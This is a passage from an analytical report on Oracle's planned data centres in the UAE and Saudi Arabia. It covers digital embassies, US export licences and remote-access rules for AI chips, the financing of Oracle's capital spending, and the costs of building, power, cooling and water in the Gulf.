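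The UAE has the more useful plan for its own data, because its talks with India concern digital embassies "between" the two countries. The Indian Embassy in the UAE's *Joint Statement* (2026) says the two countries' leaders told officials in January 2026 to explore setting them up. The Tribune's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing digital embassies* reported that India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, called the concept new and said the two sides might first have to work out a regulatory framework. India still had no working data embassy in August, according to IMPRI's *The future of Statehood in Cyberspace*, so this protection did not exist during the war.

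At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, G42 also announced a framework for digital embassies, based on agreements between governments and supported by its partnership with Microsoft (The National, 2026). G42's description of the framework as an emerging "de-facto model" for sovereign AI is a sales claim, and the company does not appear to have announced a finished agreement with any country.

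Oracle says even less about its digital embassies, and the summary of Nagraj's report does not make clear whose data would go where. If Oracle means that foreign governments could store data in its new Gulf data centres, they may hesitate to put a backup near a war. If it means that the UAE could keep data in an Oracle region in Europe or India, the product would directly address what happened in March. Oracle does not appear to have announced a treaty, host country or customer for either arrangement.

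Oracle has suitable technology. The OneCloud service from e& enterprise keeps everything inside the UAE, according to Oracle's *New sovereign cloud for an AI future* (2025), which helps with data residency but not with surviving a national emergency. Oracle also offers governments a pair of dedicated regions (*Sovereign Cloud*). For defence and intelligence agencies, it offers a cloud with no outside connection, which it says it can build in as little as 12 months (Oracle, 2026). Oracle could place any of these abroad if a government asked, but only the host state can promise that its police will not enter them.

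### What a copy abroad cannot guarantee

A digital embassy depends on the host's good faith. If Luxembourg broke its promise, Estonia could go to arbitration, but the arbitrators could not enforce their ruling. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) argues that Estonia's arrangement worked partly because Luxembourg is stable and EU law protects both sides. No comparable body of law would protect an agreement between the UAE and India, though their close trade ties would make a breach costly for both.

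American law is a separate problem that a treaty between two other countries does not solve. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American authorities with a valid legal order can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. A company can challenge some orders in court, but the act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have an agreement with the US, and neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have one. A government might also claim sovereign immunity for its records, but the outcome would be uncertain.

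The Estonian treaty protects equipment that Estonia owns. A government that rented Oracle's machines would need different wording, and an American company would still be involved. The most important factor is whether Oracle can read the data. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, Oracle can hand over only scrambled files. This works well for stored backups but is harder for AI, because a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it. Some modern chips can keep the data hidden from the machine's operator during processing. Local operation, as under Oracle Alloy, may also reduce Oracle's access, but a court would look at what Oracle can do, regardless of whose name is on the service.

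A customer who mainly fears missiles may accept this risk, because an American court order would expose the data without destroying it. A defence ministry probably wouldn't, so it has a reason to keep its most secret files in a bunker at home and send only less sensitive ones abroad.

A distant copy also needs working cables. Iran's October threat included them, and damage to cables in the Red Sea in September 2025 slowed internet traffic in several countries, including the UAE. If every fast route failed, the copy abroad would stop receiving changes and fall hours or days behind, instead of the usual seconds. If the home site was then destroyed, the customer would lose every change made since the routes failed. People in Dubai might also be unable to reach a working service in Frankfurt. Having routes through different seas and over land makes losing all of them less likely. Satellites could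 carry the most urgent traffic, but not a whole country's banking and AI use.

For AI customers, the shortage of GPUs is probably the hardest problem. A model is easy to save, since one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes and could cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. But the customer then needs GPUs to run it on, and nearly all of Oracle's were already taken in September. Whatever was free was probably scattered in small lots across many regions, so a customer with 4,000 chips in Abu Dhabi could not count on finding 4,000 together elsewhere the next morning. Nobody could quickly replace the far larger number planned for Stargate UAE.

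The host country might want its spare chips too, especially if the same crisis had sent other customers there. The World Economic Forum suggests that agreements include time-limited guarantees of access for this situation. Without such a guarantee, a customer would have to reserve GPUs abroad and either pay for them to sit idle or use them for less urgent work that it could stop in an emergency. Most customers will probably reserve enough for a few essential services and accept that the rest would have to wait.

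## Which American chips may be installed there?

Oracle can install Nvidia's most powerful AI chips in the UAE without an export licence, because the United States exempted Oracle and seven other American companies in July 2026. The exemption does not cover Saudi Arabia, where Oracle almost certainly needs a licence for the same chips. In both countries, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts how much computing power Oracle can rent to Chinese companies.

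### Which chips need a licence, and who applies?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. It classifies AI chips by performance, so its rules cover the strongest chips from AMD and Google as well as Nvidia's. The top category, 3A090.a, includes the most advanced GPUs, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). A second category, 3A090.b, covers less powerful chips, and related categories cover servers containing these chips.

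Ordinary processors fall outside these categories. If Oracle's new Gulf data centres mainly run databases and accounting software, the AI chip rules will hardly affect them.

The controls also apply to chips that never pass through the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but the United States claims authority over chips made anywhere if they depend on American technology. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips is responsible for getting the licence. For a sale to G42, that would normally be the seller, but a cloud company that ships servers to its own data centre may itself be the exporter. Microsoft obtained a licence for the UAE two weeks before G42 was approved, according to Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025).

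### How did the rules change?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022, mainly to target China. It later extended the licence requirement to groups of countries, including one it had drawn up to control missile technology. The UAE was in that group, so advanced chips for its data centres needed licences.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for the top chips worldwide. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, though it did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The announcement changed less for the Gulf than for most places, because BIS kept enforcing the older licence requirement there.

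The United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI that same week in May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf. According to the White House, the UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. For Stargate UAE, that would mean at least another gigawatt in the United States. The UAE also promised to tighten its protections against the diversion of American technology, but its government does not appear to have published a promise to end all AI work with China. G42 had gone further on its own in late 2023, when its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

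The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership on 18 November 2025. The next day the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and HUMAIN. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows both companies to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" Nvidia GB300 chips, which is usually taken to mean 35,000 each. The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish.

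The known Saudi terms include a US ban on Chinese equipment in the data centres, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*. The negotiators also discussed where HUMAIN would store the chips, who would have access to them and what network they would join. Saudi Arabia accepted safeguards but limited what it would agree to.

On 10 July 2026, BIS gave the UAE much broader access by taking it out of the missile technology group and letting a list of approved recipients import AI chips without a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's help during "Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran in the war that damaged Amazon's data centres.

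### Does Oracle get better terms than G42 or HUMAIN?

In the UAE, Oracle's approval for American chips has no expiry date and covers its subsidiaries, while G42's expires in April 2027.

| Who receives the chips | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oracle, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, in the UAE | No licence needed |
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
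| G42 and its cloud business Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |
| Oracle in Saudi Arabia | Licence almost certainly needed |
| HUMAIN | Licence needed; approved in 2025 for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |

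G42 and Core42 are supposed to "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again. The rule does not define that phrase. A new holding company in Delaware might be enough, or BIS might want American owners, which would be a major change for a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. If G42 missed the deadline, it could probably keep using chips it had already received, since the licence requirement applies to exports and transfers. Further deliveries to Stargate UAE might have to go to Oracle or OpenAI.

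Applicants to the list should get an answer within 35 days. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, and BIS has five more to tell the applicant. The Commerce Secretary first consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, so approval is as much a political decision as a technical one.

The exemption applies only if the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient) and every end user of the chips are on the list. Oracle's public regions should meet this test even when an unlisted bank rents the machines, because BIS has long treated renting computing power differently from exporting a chip. A dedicated region is less certain to meet it, because the machines are in the customer's own building. A ministry would qualify as a government agency, but a state-owned telecoms company would not. If e& enterprise needed AI chips for its version of Oracle's cloud, whether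 the exemption applied might depend on which company received and controlled them.

Oracle's 4,000-GPU cluster in Abu Dhabi predates the exemption by eight months, so Oracle or its supplier presumably had a licence for it. Neither appears to have published the licence's terms. The July rule also makes it easier for Oracle to import certain security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for its Emirati data centres.

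The July rule has no comparable list for Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN's approval does not cover Oracle, but its need for one shows that the licence requirement applied in Saudi Arabia in 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule restored the earlier requirements for the affected country groups. It exempts American-owned companies in five newly controlled countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), but not in Saudi Arabia. Oracle may already hold a Saudi licence, but if it doesn't, large AI clusters will be easier to add in Abu Dhabi than in Riyadh.

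### How much of a site would 35,000 chips fill?

An allowance of 35,000 GB300 chips would fill a little over two-fifths of a 200-megawatt site, the size of Stargate UAE's first phase. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so 35,000 would need about 486 racks. In 2025, Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, published a design for these racks that allows up to 142 kilowatts each.

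- The racks would draw up to 486 × 142 kW, or about 69 MW.
- If cooling and electrical losses add 25 per cent, the total is about 86 MW.
- 86 MW is 43 per cent of 200 MW.

The 25 per cent is an assumption. A very efficient site might add 15 per cent and an inefficient one 40, particularly in an Abu Dhabi summer, which gives a range of 79 to 97 MW. If the 200 MW excludes cooling, the chips would use 35 per cent of it. Actual consumption would usually be lower than these figures, because the racks do not all reach their maximum at once.

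G42's November 2025 allowance was far too small for the first phase, which would probably hold about 100,000 chips. The partners would have needed further licences for roughly 65,000. The July exemption removed that requirement. It matters much more for the full gigawatt, which would hold half a million chips, about 14 times G42's original allowance.

### What does the November 2026 rule require?

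Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips in the Gulf that it was not allowed to buy. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai has needed a licence to receive such chips since 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From May 2025, however, BIS warned that training a model for a Chinese company could need a licence if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that it was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

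The new rule covers advanced chips supplied to data centres anywhere in the world. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China and have long included Iraq and Lebanon, whose companies are natural customers for a cloud in the Gulf.

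"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, based on Nvidia's published top speed, so 200 of them reach it, and they fit into three racks. A Gulf operator with tens of thousands of GPUs could therefore exceed the limit by renting out less than 1 per cent of them.

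TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. Apparently, a customer with 150 GB300s for a year would stay under the limit, while one with 300 for a week would exceed it.

The July exemption does not release Oracle from the November rule, which controls how chips are used. BIS said in July that its approvals do not override such controls. To comply, Oracle has to find out who ultimately owns each customer that rents GPUs, including indirect owners, and add up what the customers from the listed countries use. It then has to keep the total below the limit or get a licence, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

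This is harder for a cloud company than for the owner of a single building, for two reasons. First, the limit applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data to one another. Oracle's Dubai and Abu Dhabi regions back each other up, so BIS might count them together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest. Second, the rule covers indirect access, but when e& enterprise resells Oracle's cloud under its own name, it signs the contract and may be the only company that knows who the customer is.

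The duty to get a licence continues after the chips arrive. If a Gulf data centre starts serving a large Chinese customer two years from now, its owner or operator will need a licence, according to the official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Operators that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's claims about the legality of those earlier services are contestable, so these operators may not accept that they did anything wrong.

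BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. This could matter to Oracle, which has long hosted TikTok, though it is unclear whether Oracle does any of that hosting in the Gulf. Training a large language model for a Chinese company would not qualify for the exemption.

Oracle does not appear to have disclosed how much GPU capacity its Gulf regions rent to Chinese companies. If they rent out very little, the rule will mostly mean more paperwork for Oracle. It could matter more for campuses that need foreign customers, because it makes Chinese companies, a large group of potential tenants, much harder to serve.

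### The dispute over the exports

Supporters argue that selling chips ties the Gulf to American technology. A company that builds on Nvidia's chips also trains its engineers on Nvidia's software, which makes a later switch to the Chinese supplier Huawei expensive. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for later deals. Reuters' *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is increasingly important to Washington's strategy on Iran and that the exemption creates revenue for American technology companies. The UAE's ambassador in Washington presents the country's spending on American data centres and chip factories as part of the same partnership with the United States (Al Otaiba, 2025).

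The ban on Chinese equipment in Saudi data centres is probably the supporters' best evidence, because it is a specific concession that Washington got in return for chips. But Washington may have been able to ask for more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. If that was right, the Gulf states had no other supplier for projects on this scale, so the threat that they would turn to Huawei was weak. The estimate is now a year and a half old, and the threat may be more credible today.

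#### Could the chips end up serving China?

Critics worry about smuggling and remote access. Smuggling is a real concern in a trading hub like the UAE, where BIS keeps an export control officer and says illicit procurement networks might exploit the country's transport links. But GB300 racks are ill-suited to smuggling because each weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and an inspector can count them. Loose chips and small servers are easier to move, especially through a company that nobody inspects.

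Remote access is the greater risk because the chips stay where the licence requires. An inspector could find every rack in place while a Chinese laboratory used them all through a company registered in Dubai. In November, BIS closed part of this gap to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its export restrictions, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It had exempted the UAE's main buyers from licensing four months earlier, which supports the critics' complaint that the safeguards came after the chips.

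Supporters can now answer that the rule covers both routes, and that BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. How well this works will depend on enforcement. The limit of about 200 chips is strict, but an operator that does not check carefully who owns its customers may never discover that it has exceeded the limit.

Washington has also weakened its own case for strict controls. In January 2026 it began to review some sales of advanced chips to China itself, including the Nvidia H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Stopping a Chinese company from renting H200s in Abu Dhabi achieves less if it can apply to buy them directly. The case for strict controls still holds for the GB300, which is much more powerful.

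Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to the July exemption on different grounds. She called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security, according to ChinaTechNews's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family. This is a serious conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that the payment influenced the rule. MGX received only a promise of favourable review, which is less than G42 or Oracle got.

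#### Is it safe to depend on them?

Iran has shown that it can put data centres in the Gulf out of service for months. An American AI company that relied on Abu Dhabi could lose a large part of its computing in one night. However, the amounts approved in 2025 were small. If G42 and HUMAIN each bought their full 35,000, the total would be less than a quarter of the GPUs that Oracle delivered to its AI customers worldwide between June and early September 2026. If the UAE keeps its promise to match its own data centres with American ones, that should also limit the dependence. But losing a 5 GW campus would hurt American companies even if they had plenty of capacity at home.

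#### Who controls how the chips are used?

Voters cannot remove the government in either the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and AI makes it cheaper to monitor what people write, where they go and whom they meet. Critics can point to the UAE's arrests of people who filmed Iranian attacks as a sign of how such tools might be used. They can also point to the July rule, which lets the UAE's government agencies and armed forces buy AI chips without a licence. BIS therefore no longer reviews each of these purchases in advance, and the published conditions cover security and diversion to other countries but not domestic surveillance.

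Supporters reply that these governments will get AI anyway, and that an American operator is more likely than a Chinese one to refuse abusive work. Oracle could in principle suspend a customer that used its cloud to track dissidents, though doing so would put its business in the country at risk. It has much less power over machines that a ministry owns and runs itself. Licences let Washington attach conditions before each delivery, but it has largely given up that option for the UAE's government.

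## What will it cost, and who pays?

Oracle does not appear to have published the cost of its new data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and there seem to be no outside estimates. The cost will depend mostly on how many AI chips they hold. By a rough calculation, a 100 MW GPU site in the UAE would need about $4.2 billion of computing equipment and about $900 million for the building and its power supply. Its electricity would cost about $53 million a year. A local host partner would probably pay for the building, while Oracle or its customers would buy the chips.

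### How the bill divides

Oracle leases "substantially all" of its about 181 data centre locations worldwide, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to American regulators. The landlord pays for the site and recovers the money through years of rent.

Rent and electricity are large running costs that mostly fall outside Oracle's capital expenditure, which is its spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Oracle's long-term liabilities for operating leases rose from $11.5 billion to $26.6 billion in the year to May 2026, presumably mostly because of data centres. The $26.6 billion excludes leases that had not yet begun.

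In the Gulf, data centre landlords are often state-backed. Oracle's host in Riyadh, for example, belongs to stc, a telecoms group that is mostly state-owned. Majed (2026) writes in *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale*, an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, that the region's sovereign wealth funds often follow mandates from their countries' leaders, which can make them less sensitive to price. A state-backed landlord may therefore accept a lower rent than a private one would need, in which case the Gulf state would in effect pay the difference. But these funds have many other projects to pay for, so Oracle cannot count on such terms indefinitely.

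Oracle's accounts suggest that equipment costs roughly $42 million per megawatt. Oracle delivered 850 MW between June and early September, 73 per cent of its deliveries in the whole previous financial year, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That makes about 2,010 MW over the two periods, during which Oracle's capital expenditure was $84 billion. Most of this money probably went on chips, servers and network equipment, because Oracle leases its buildings. The estimate may be too high because Oracle buys some equipment months before it delivers a site. It may also be too low because it leaves out chips that customers bought themselves.

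| 100 MW AI site in the UAE | Who would probably pay | Initial cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, cooling and power supply | Host partner, which recovers it through rent | $920 million | $46 million over 20 years |
| Chips, servers and network | Oracle or its customers | $4.2 billion | $840 million over five years |
| Electricity | Oracle, directly or through the host | None | $53 million |

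Equipment makes up about nine-tenths of the annual total. The 20-year and five-year lifetimes are assumptions, and the table leaves out interest, staff, repairs and insurance. If Oracle's new sites mainly run databases and business software, their equipment will probably cost much less per megawatt.

At these rates, the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would cost about $9 billion for the buildings and $42 billion for the equipment. The reported price of $30 billion therefore probably leaves out some of the chips. The $9 billion for the buildings falls within Analysys Mason's estimate of $8–10 billion for the site, which supports the idea that the estimate leaves out most of the chips.

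The partners in Stargate UAE do not appear to have disclosed who will buy its chips. This is the largest gap in what is known about Oracle's costs in the Gulf. If Oracle buys them all, the site could cost the company tens of billions of dollars, but if G42 or OpenAI does, Oracle might spend very little of its own money there.

### Where does Oracle get the money?

Oracle spends more than its business brings in. In the financial year to May 2026, its operations generated $32.0 billion in cash, while its capital expenditure rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $23.7 billion. Without $4.6 billion that customers had paid in advance, it would have been about minus $28 billion.

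Oracle covered the gap mainly by borrowing. In its June results, Oracle (2026) reported that it had raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity during the year. Its total borrowings rose from about $93 billion to $130 billion, and its interest expense was $4.6 billion. Over the summer it sold another $20 billion of ordinary shares. Oracle does not have to repay this money, but issuing the shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

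Oracle forecast in September that its capital expenditure would be much higher in the year to May 2027, at $90–95 billion (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Customers' advance payments should reduce the net cost to no more than $70 billion. Outlook Business reported in June that Hilary Maxson, Oracle's finance chief, expected customers to repay $20–25 billion but had given no timeline. Some of that money arrived in the quarter to August, when customers' advance payments reduced the net cost of Oracle's $28.5 billion capital expenditure to $18.0 billion.

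#### When customers bring their own chips

By June, customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in Oracle's large AI contracts. When a customer prepays, Oracle buys the GPUs and records the purchase as capital expenditure. When a customer supplies its own GPUs, which Oracle calls "bring your own hardware", Oracle installs and runs them but does not record their cost as its own spending.

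A third method is vendor financing, in which a supplier delivers equipment now and lets Oracle pay for it later.

At $42 million per megawatt, the 7 GW that Oracle intends to add in the next couple of years would need about $290 billion of equipment. If its capital spending in the year to May 2028 is similar to this year's, Oracle will spend about $185 billion over the two years. Customers and suppliers would then have to provide most of the remaining $100 billion or so, unless Oracle has already bought much of the equipment.

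Customer-supplied chips reduce Oracle's risk but do not eliminate it. If OpenAI brought its own GPUs to a site and later left, it could take them, and Oracle would probably still owe rent on the building. Oracle is also likely to earn less from a customer that owns the chips, because it cannot charge that customer rent for them.

### What did Oracle promise investors?

At an investor day on 28 October 2026, the day before The National reported the Gulf expansion, Oracle promised to limit its fundraising. Oracle (2026) targets more than $225 billion in revenue for fiscal 2030, which ends in May 2030, and an operating margin above 40 per cent before certain costs. The revenue target is more than three times its fiscal 2026 revenue of $67.4 billion.

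Reports from the event give the targets for spending and cash:

- Capital expenditure will peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then fall, according to Cailian Press's *Oracle surges 10%* (2026, in Chinese).
- Free cash flow will turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, between December 2027 and May 2028. It should reach about $30 billion in fiscal 2029, a year for which analysts had expected it to stay negative.
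- Oracle will raise no more than $20 billion of additional money by May 2030, half from shares and half from debt, as Dina (2026), in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*, reports from the company's statement.
- Total data centre capacity will pass 10 GW by May 2028.

The $20 billion is the second half of the roughly $40 billion that Oracle said in June it would raise in fiscal 2027. Maxson called it the "final amount" needed for this round of investment, but it does not include new loans that replace old ones. A limit on fundraising also doesn't restrict rent, vendor financing or customers' advance payments, so Oracle's obligations can keep growing even if it keeps to that amount.

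The limit leaves Oracle a fair amount of room. It had $32 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of May. The $20 billion of shares it has sold and the $20 billion still to come would bring that to $72 billion. Two years of dividends at the current rate would take about $12 billion. If Oracle refinances its debts as they fall due, it could have nearly $60 billion of negative free cash flow over fiscal 2027 and 2028 before running out of cash. It used about $5 billion of that in the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

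### Why were investors worried?

Oracle has less revenue than Microsoft or Amazon to pay for its data centres, and it depends heavily on OpenAI, which loses money. Dunya News' *Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in fiscal 2028* (2026) lists these as investors' main concerns. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would lose much of its backlog but still have its debts and leases.

Lenders' doubts show in Oracle's borrowing costs. Its 40-year bonds due in September 2065 pay 6.10 per cent interest, while those issued about five months later, due in February 2066, pay 6.85 per cent. On $10 billion of debt, that difference costs $75 million a year. General interest rates may explain part of the rise. But when Oracle announced the second round of borrowing, Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) reported that bond yields had climbed for major technology borrowers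 and that trading in credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay, had surged. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, the grade for risky borrowers.

Shareholders have changed their minds several times. In March, Oracle's free cash flow over the previous year was minus $24.7 billion, but its shares rose nearly 10 per cent in after-hours trading because revenue was growing quickly (Gerut, 2026, *Oracle blows investors away with 22% 'hyper growth'*). In June, free cash flow was slightly better, but the shares fell 7 per cent. By then, Oracle had exceeded its $50 billion forecast for capital expenditure by $5.7 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). The eMarketer analyst Jacob Bourne said "the demand is real" but thought the funding question was "getting harder, not easier" (The Standard,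 *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates*).

Oracle mainly argues that it can keep growing without an equal increase in its own capital spending. Clay Magouyrk, its co-chief executive, told analysts in September that the money "does not have to be Oracle CapEx". Maxson added that each project produces a lot of cash soon after it starts running. She expected a project to turn about 100 per cent of its earnings, after tax but before interest and depreciation, into free cash flow.

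Maxson's answer is less reassuring than it sounds because her measure leaves out depreciation, which spreads the cost of the chips over their lifetime. Such a measure will look good once Oracle has paid for the chips, but the project still has to earn back their cost before they become obsolete. Oracle's success in renting out four-year-old GPUs at higher prices is better evidence that it can, though the shortage behind those prices may not last.

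In September Maxson declined to say when free cash flow would turn positive. She gave a date seven weeks later, and Oracle's shares closed almost 11 per cent higher that day. The analyst Anurag Rana said the plan should ease worries that spending would stay high beyond the next two years. But before the rise, the shares were about 60 per cent below their level at Oracle's investor event in October 2025, so they regained only a small part of what they had lost.

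Oracle's promise to spend less from fiscal 2029 may be the hardest to keep. Deutsche Bank analyst Brad Zelnick asked in September how Oracle could slow down if its rivals did not. If demand is still strong in 2028, Oracle will have to choose between meeting its cash target and defending its market share.

### How large are the Gulf projects beside the rest?

The Gulf is a small part of Oracle's building programme. Oracle delivered 850 MW in one quarter, more than four times the planned first phase of Stargate UAE and nearly as much as the whole site. At Abilene, Texas, it has already delivered 618 MW to a single customer. If the new data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia totalled 100 MW, they would be about 1.4 per cent of the 7 GW that Oracle plans to add.

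Oracle's reported ten-year Saudi pledge of $14 billion is similarly modest, averaging about 1.5 per cent of its planned capital expenditure for fiscal 2027 each year. Oracle could keep this pledge without endangering its cash targets. It does not appear to publish its Gulf spending separately, but it lists the Saudi riyal among its main foreign currency exposures, so its Saudi business is not trivial.

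Oracle promised investors a strict limit on new money the day before it told a newspaper about the Gulf expansion. It is unlikely to have revealed a large unfunded project so soon after that promise, so the expansion is probably small, already in the spending plan, or mostly funded by someone else.

### Is it cheaper to build in the Gulf?

Data centres are cheaper to build in the Gulf than in most other places. The consultancy Turner & Townsend puts the 2026 cost at $9.20 per watt of capacity in the UAE and $10.80 in Saudi Arabia, according to CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026). The average is $12.06 in North America and $12.76 in Europe. A 100 MW building would therefore cost $920 million in the UAE, $1.08 billion in Saudi Arabia and $1.21 billion in North America.

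The UAE was among the cheapest of 62 markets, ranking 58th by cost, though Shanghai and Mumbai were cheaper. The comparison uses a standard 60 MW design, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*. Very large campuses, or buildings with military-grade protection, could have quite different costs per watt. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost index 2025-2026*, the previous edition, describes the index as covering only construction, so its prices should not include the chips.

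Oracle would probably save less than a comparison with the North American average suggests. That average includes Silicon Valley, at $15.01 per watt, while Oracle builds its largest American sites in places such as Abilene.

Recent inflation may have widened the Gulf's cost advantage. American data centre construction costs rose by 13 per cent (International Business Times, *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%*, 2026). Turner & Townsend forecasts inflation of 5.1 per cent in 2027 for construction of all kinds in the Middle East, partly because AI projects are attracting skilled workers from other sectors (MEED, *Middle East construction cost inflation to hit 5.1% by 2027*, 2026). The two figures cover different kinds of building and different periods, so the comparison is rough.

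Despite low prices, few data centres in the Gulf have been finished. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (October 2026) described the region's pipeline as "almost entirely at the design stage". Most of these projects therefore have budgets but no final costs, and budgets drawn up before the war may be too low.

#### What does cheap electricity save?

Industrial electricity costs about $0.05 to $0.07 per kilowatt-hour in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, according to Majed. A site that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $53 million at $0.06 per kilowatt-hour.

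Majed puts the average British tariff at five to seven times the Gulf's, which implies an annual electricity bill of about $300 million for the same site in Britain. But Oracle's main alternative is the United States. At an assumed price of $0.09 per kilowatt-hour, an American site would pay $79 million a year, $26 million more than the Gulf site. That saving is about 3 per cent of the annual cost of the site's equipment, so a small difference in the price of GPUs would matter more.

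Getting power early is worth far more than getting it cheaply. If $4.2 billion of equipment lasts five years, each month it stands idle wastes about $70 million, which is more than its electricity would cost for a year in the Gulf. In Turner & Townsend's worldwide survey, 52 per cent of respondents said utility connections typically took one to two years, and 32 per cent reported longer waits. If Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could connect a site a year sooner than Texas, that would be a strong reason to build there, but no published comparison appears to show whether they can.

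Subsidies also keep Gulf electricity cheap, so the governments pay part of the cost of running the data centres. They could end the subsidies if the data centres used much more power or if oil income fell.

#### How much do heat and water add?

Heat affects a Gulf data centre more by reducing its usable capacity than by raising its bills. When it is 45°C outside, air alone cannot cool water below that temperature, so the site needs chillers, which work like large refrigerators. If the computers use 80 MW and cooling and electrical losses add 25 per cent, the site draws 100 MW. If they add 40 per cent, it draws 112 MW, and the extra 12 MW costs only about $6 million a year.

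A site whose grid connection is limited to 100 MW cannot draw the extra 12 MW. It would have to limit its computers to about 71 MW on the hottest days, or install about 11 per cent fewer chips from the start. Liquid cooling helps by removing heat from the chips efficiently, but the heat still has to leave the building.

Evaporating water removes heat more cheaply than running chillers, but the Gulf has little fresh water. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 litres, so a site that removed 100 MW of heat this way would use about 3.6 million litres a day, roughly one and a half Olympic swimming pools. Actual use would be somewhat higher, because cooling towers also need water to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind.

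This water would be a minor expense, at about $1.3 million a year if it is assumed to cost $1 per cubic metre. Supply is a bigger concern because, as Majed points out, the region depends heavily on desalination. If an attack stopped a desalination plant, an undamaged data centre that relied on evaporative cooling might still have to shut down. Chillers that use little water avoid this problem but need more electricity.

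The best cooling method also varies by city. Evaporative cooling works well in Riyadh's dry air but much less well in humid Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Jeddah. But Riyadh is far inland and gets much of its water from desalination plants on the coast.

#### Could the war cancel the savings?

The war could easily cancel the Gulf's cost advantage. Cheaper construction in the UAE would save about $14 million a year over 20 years, compared with the North American average. Adding the $26 million saved on electricity brings the total to about $40 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the value of a $5.1 billion site. War-risk insurance at that annual rate would use up the whole saving. For a Saudi site, where construction costs more, a rate of about 0.6 per cent would be enough.

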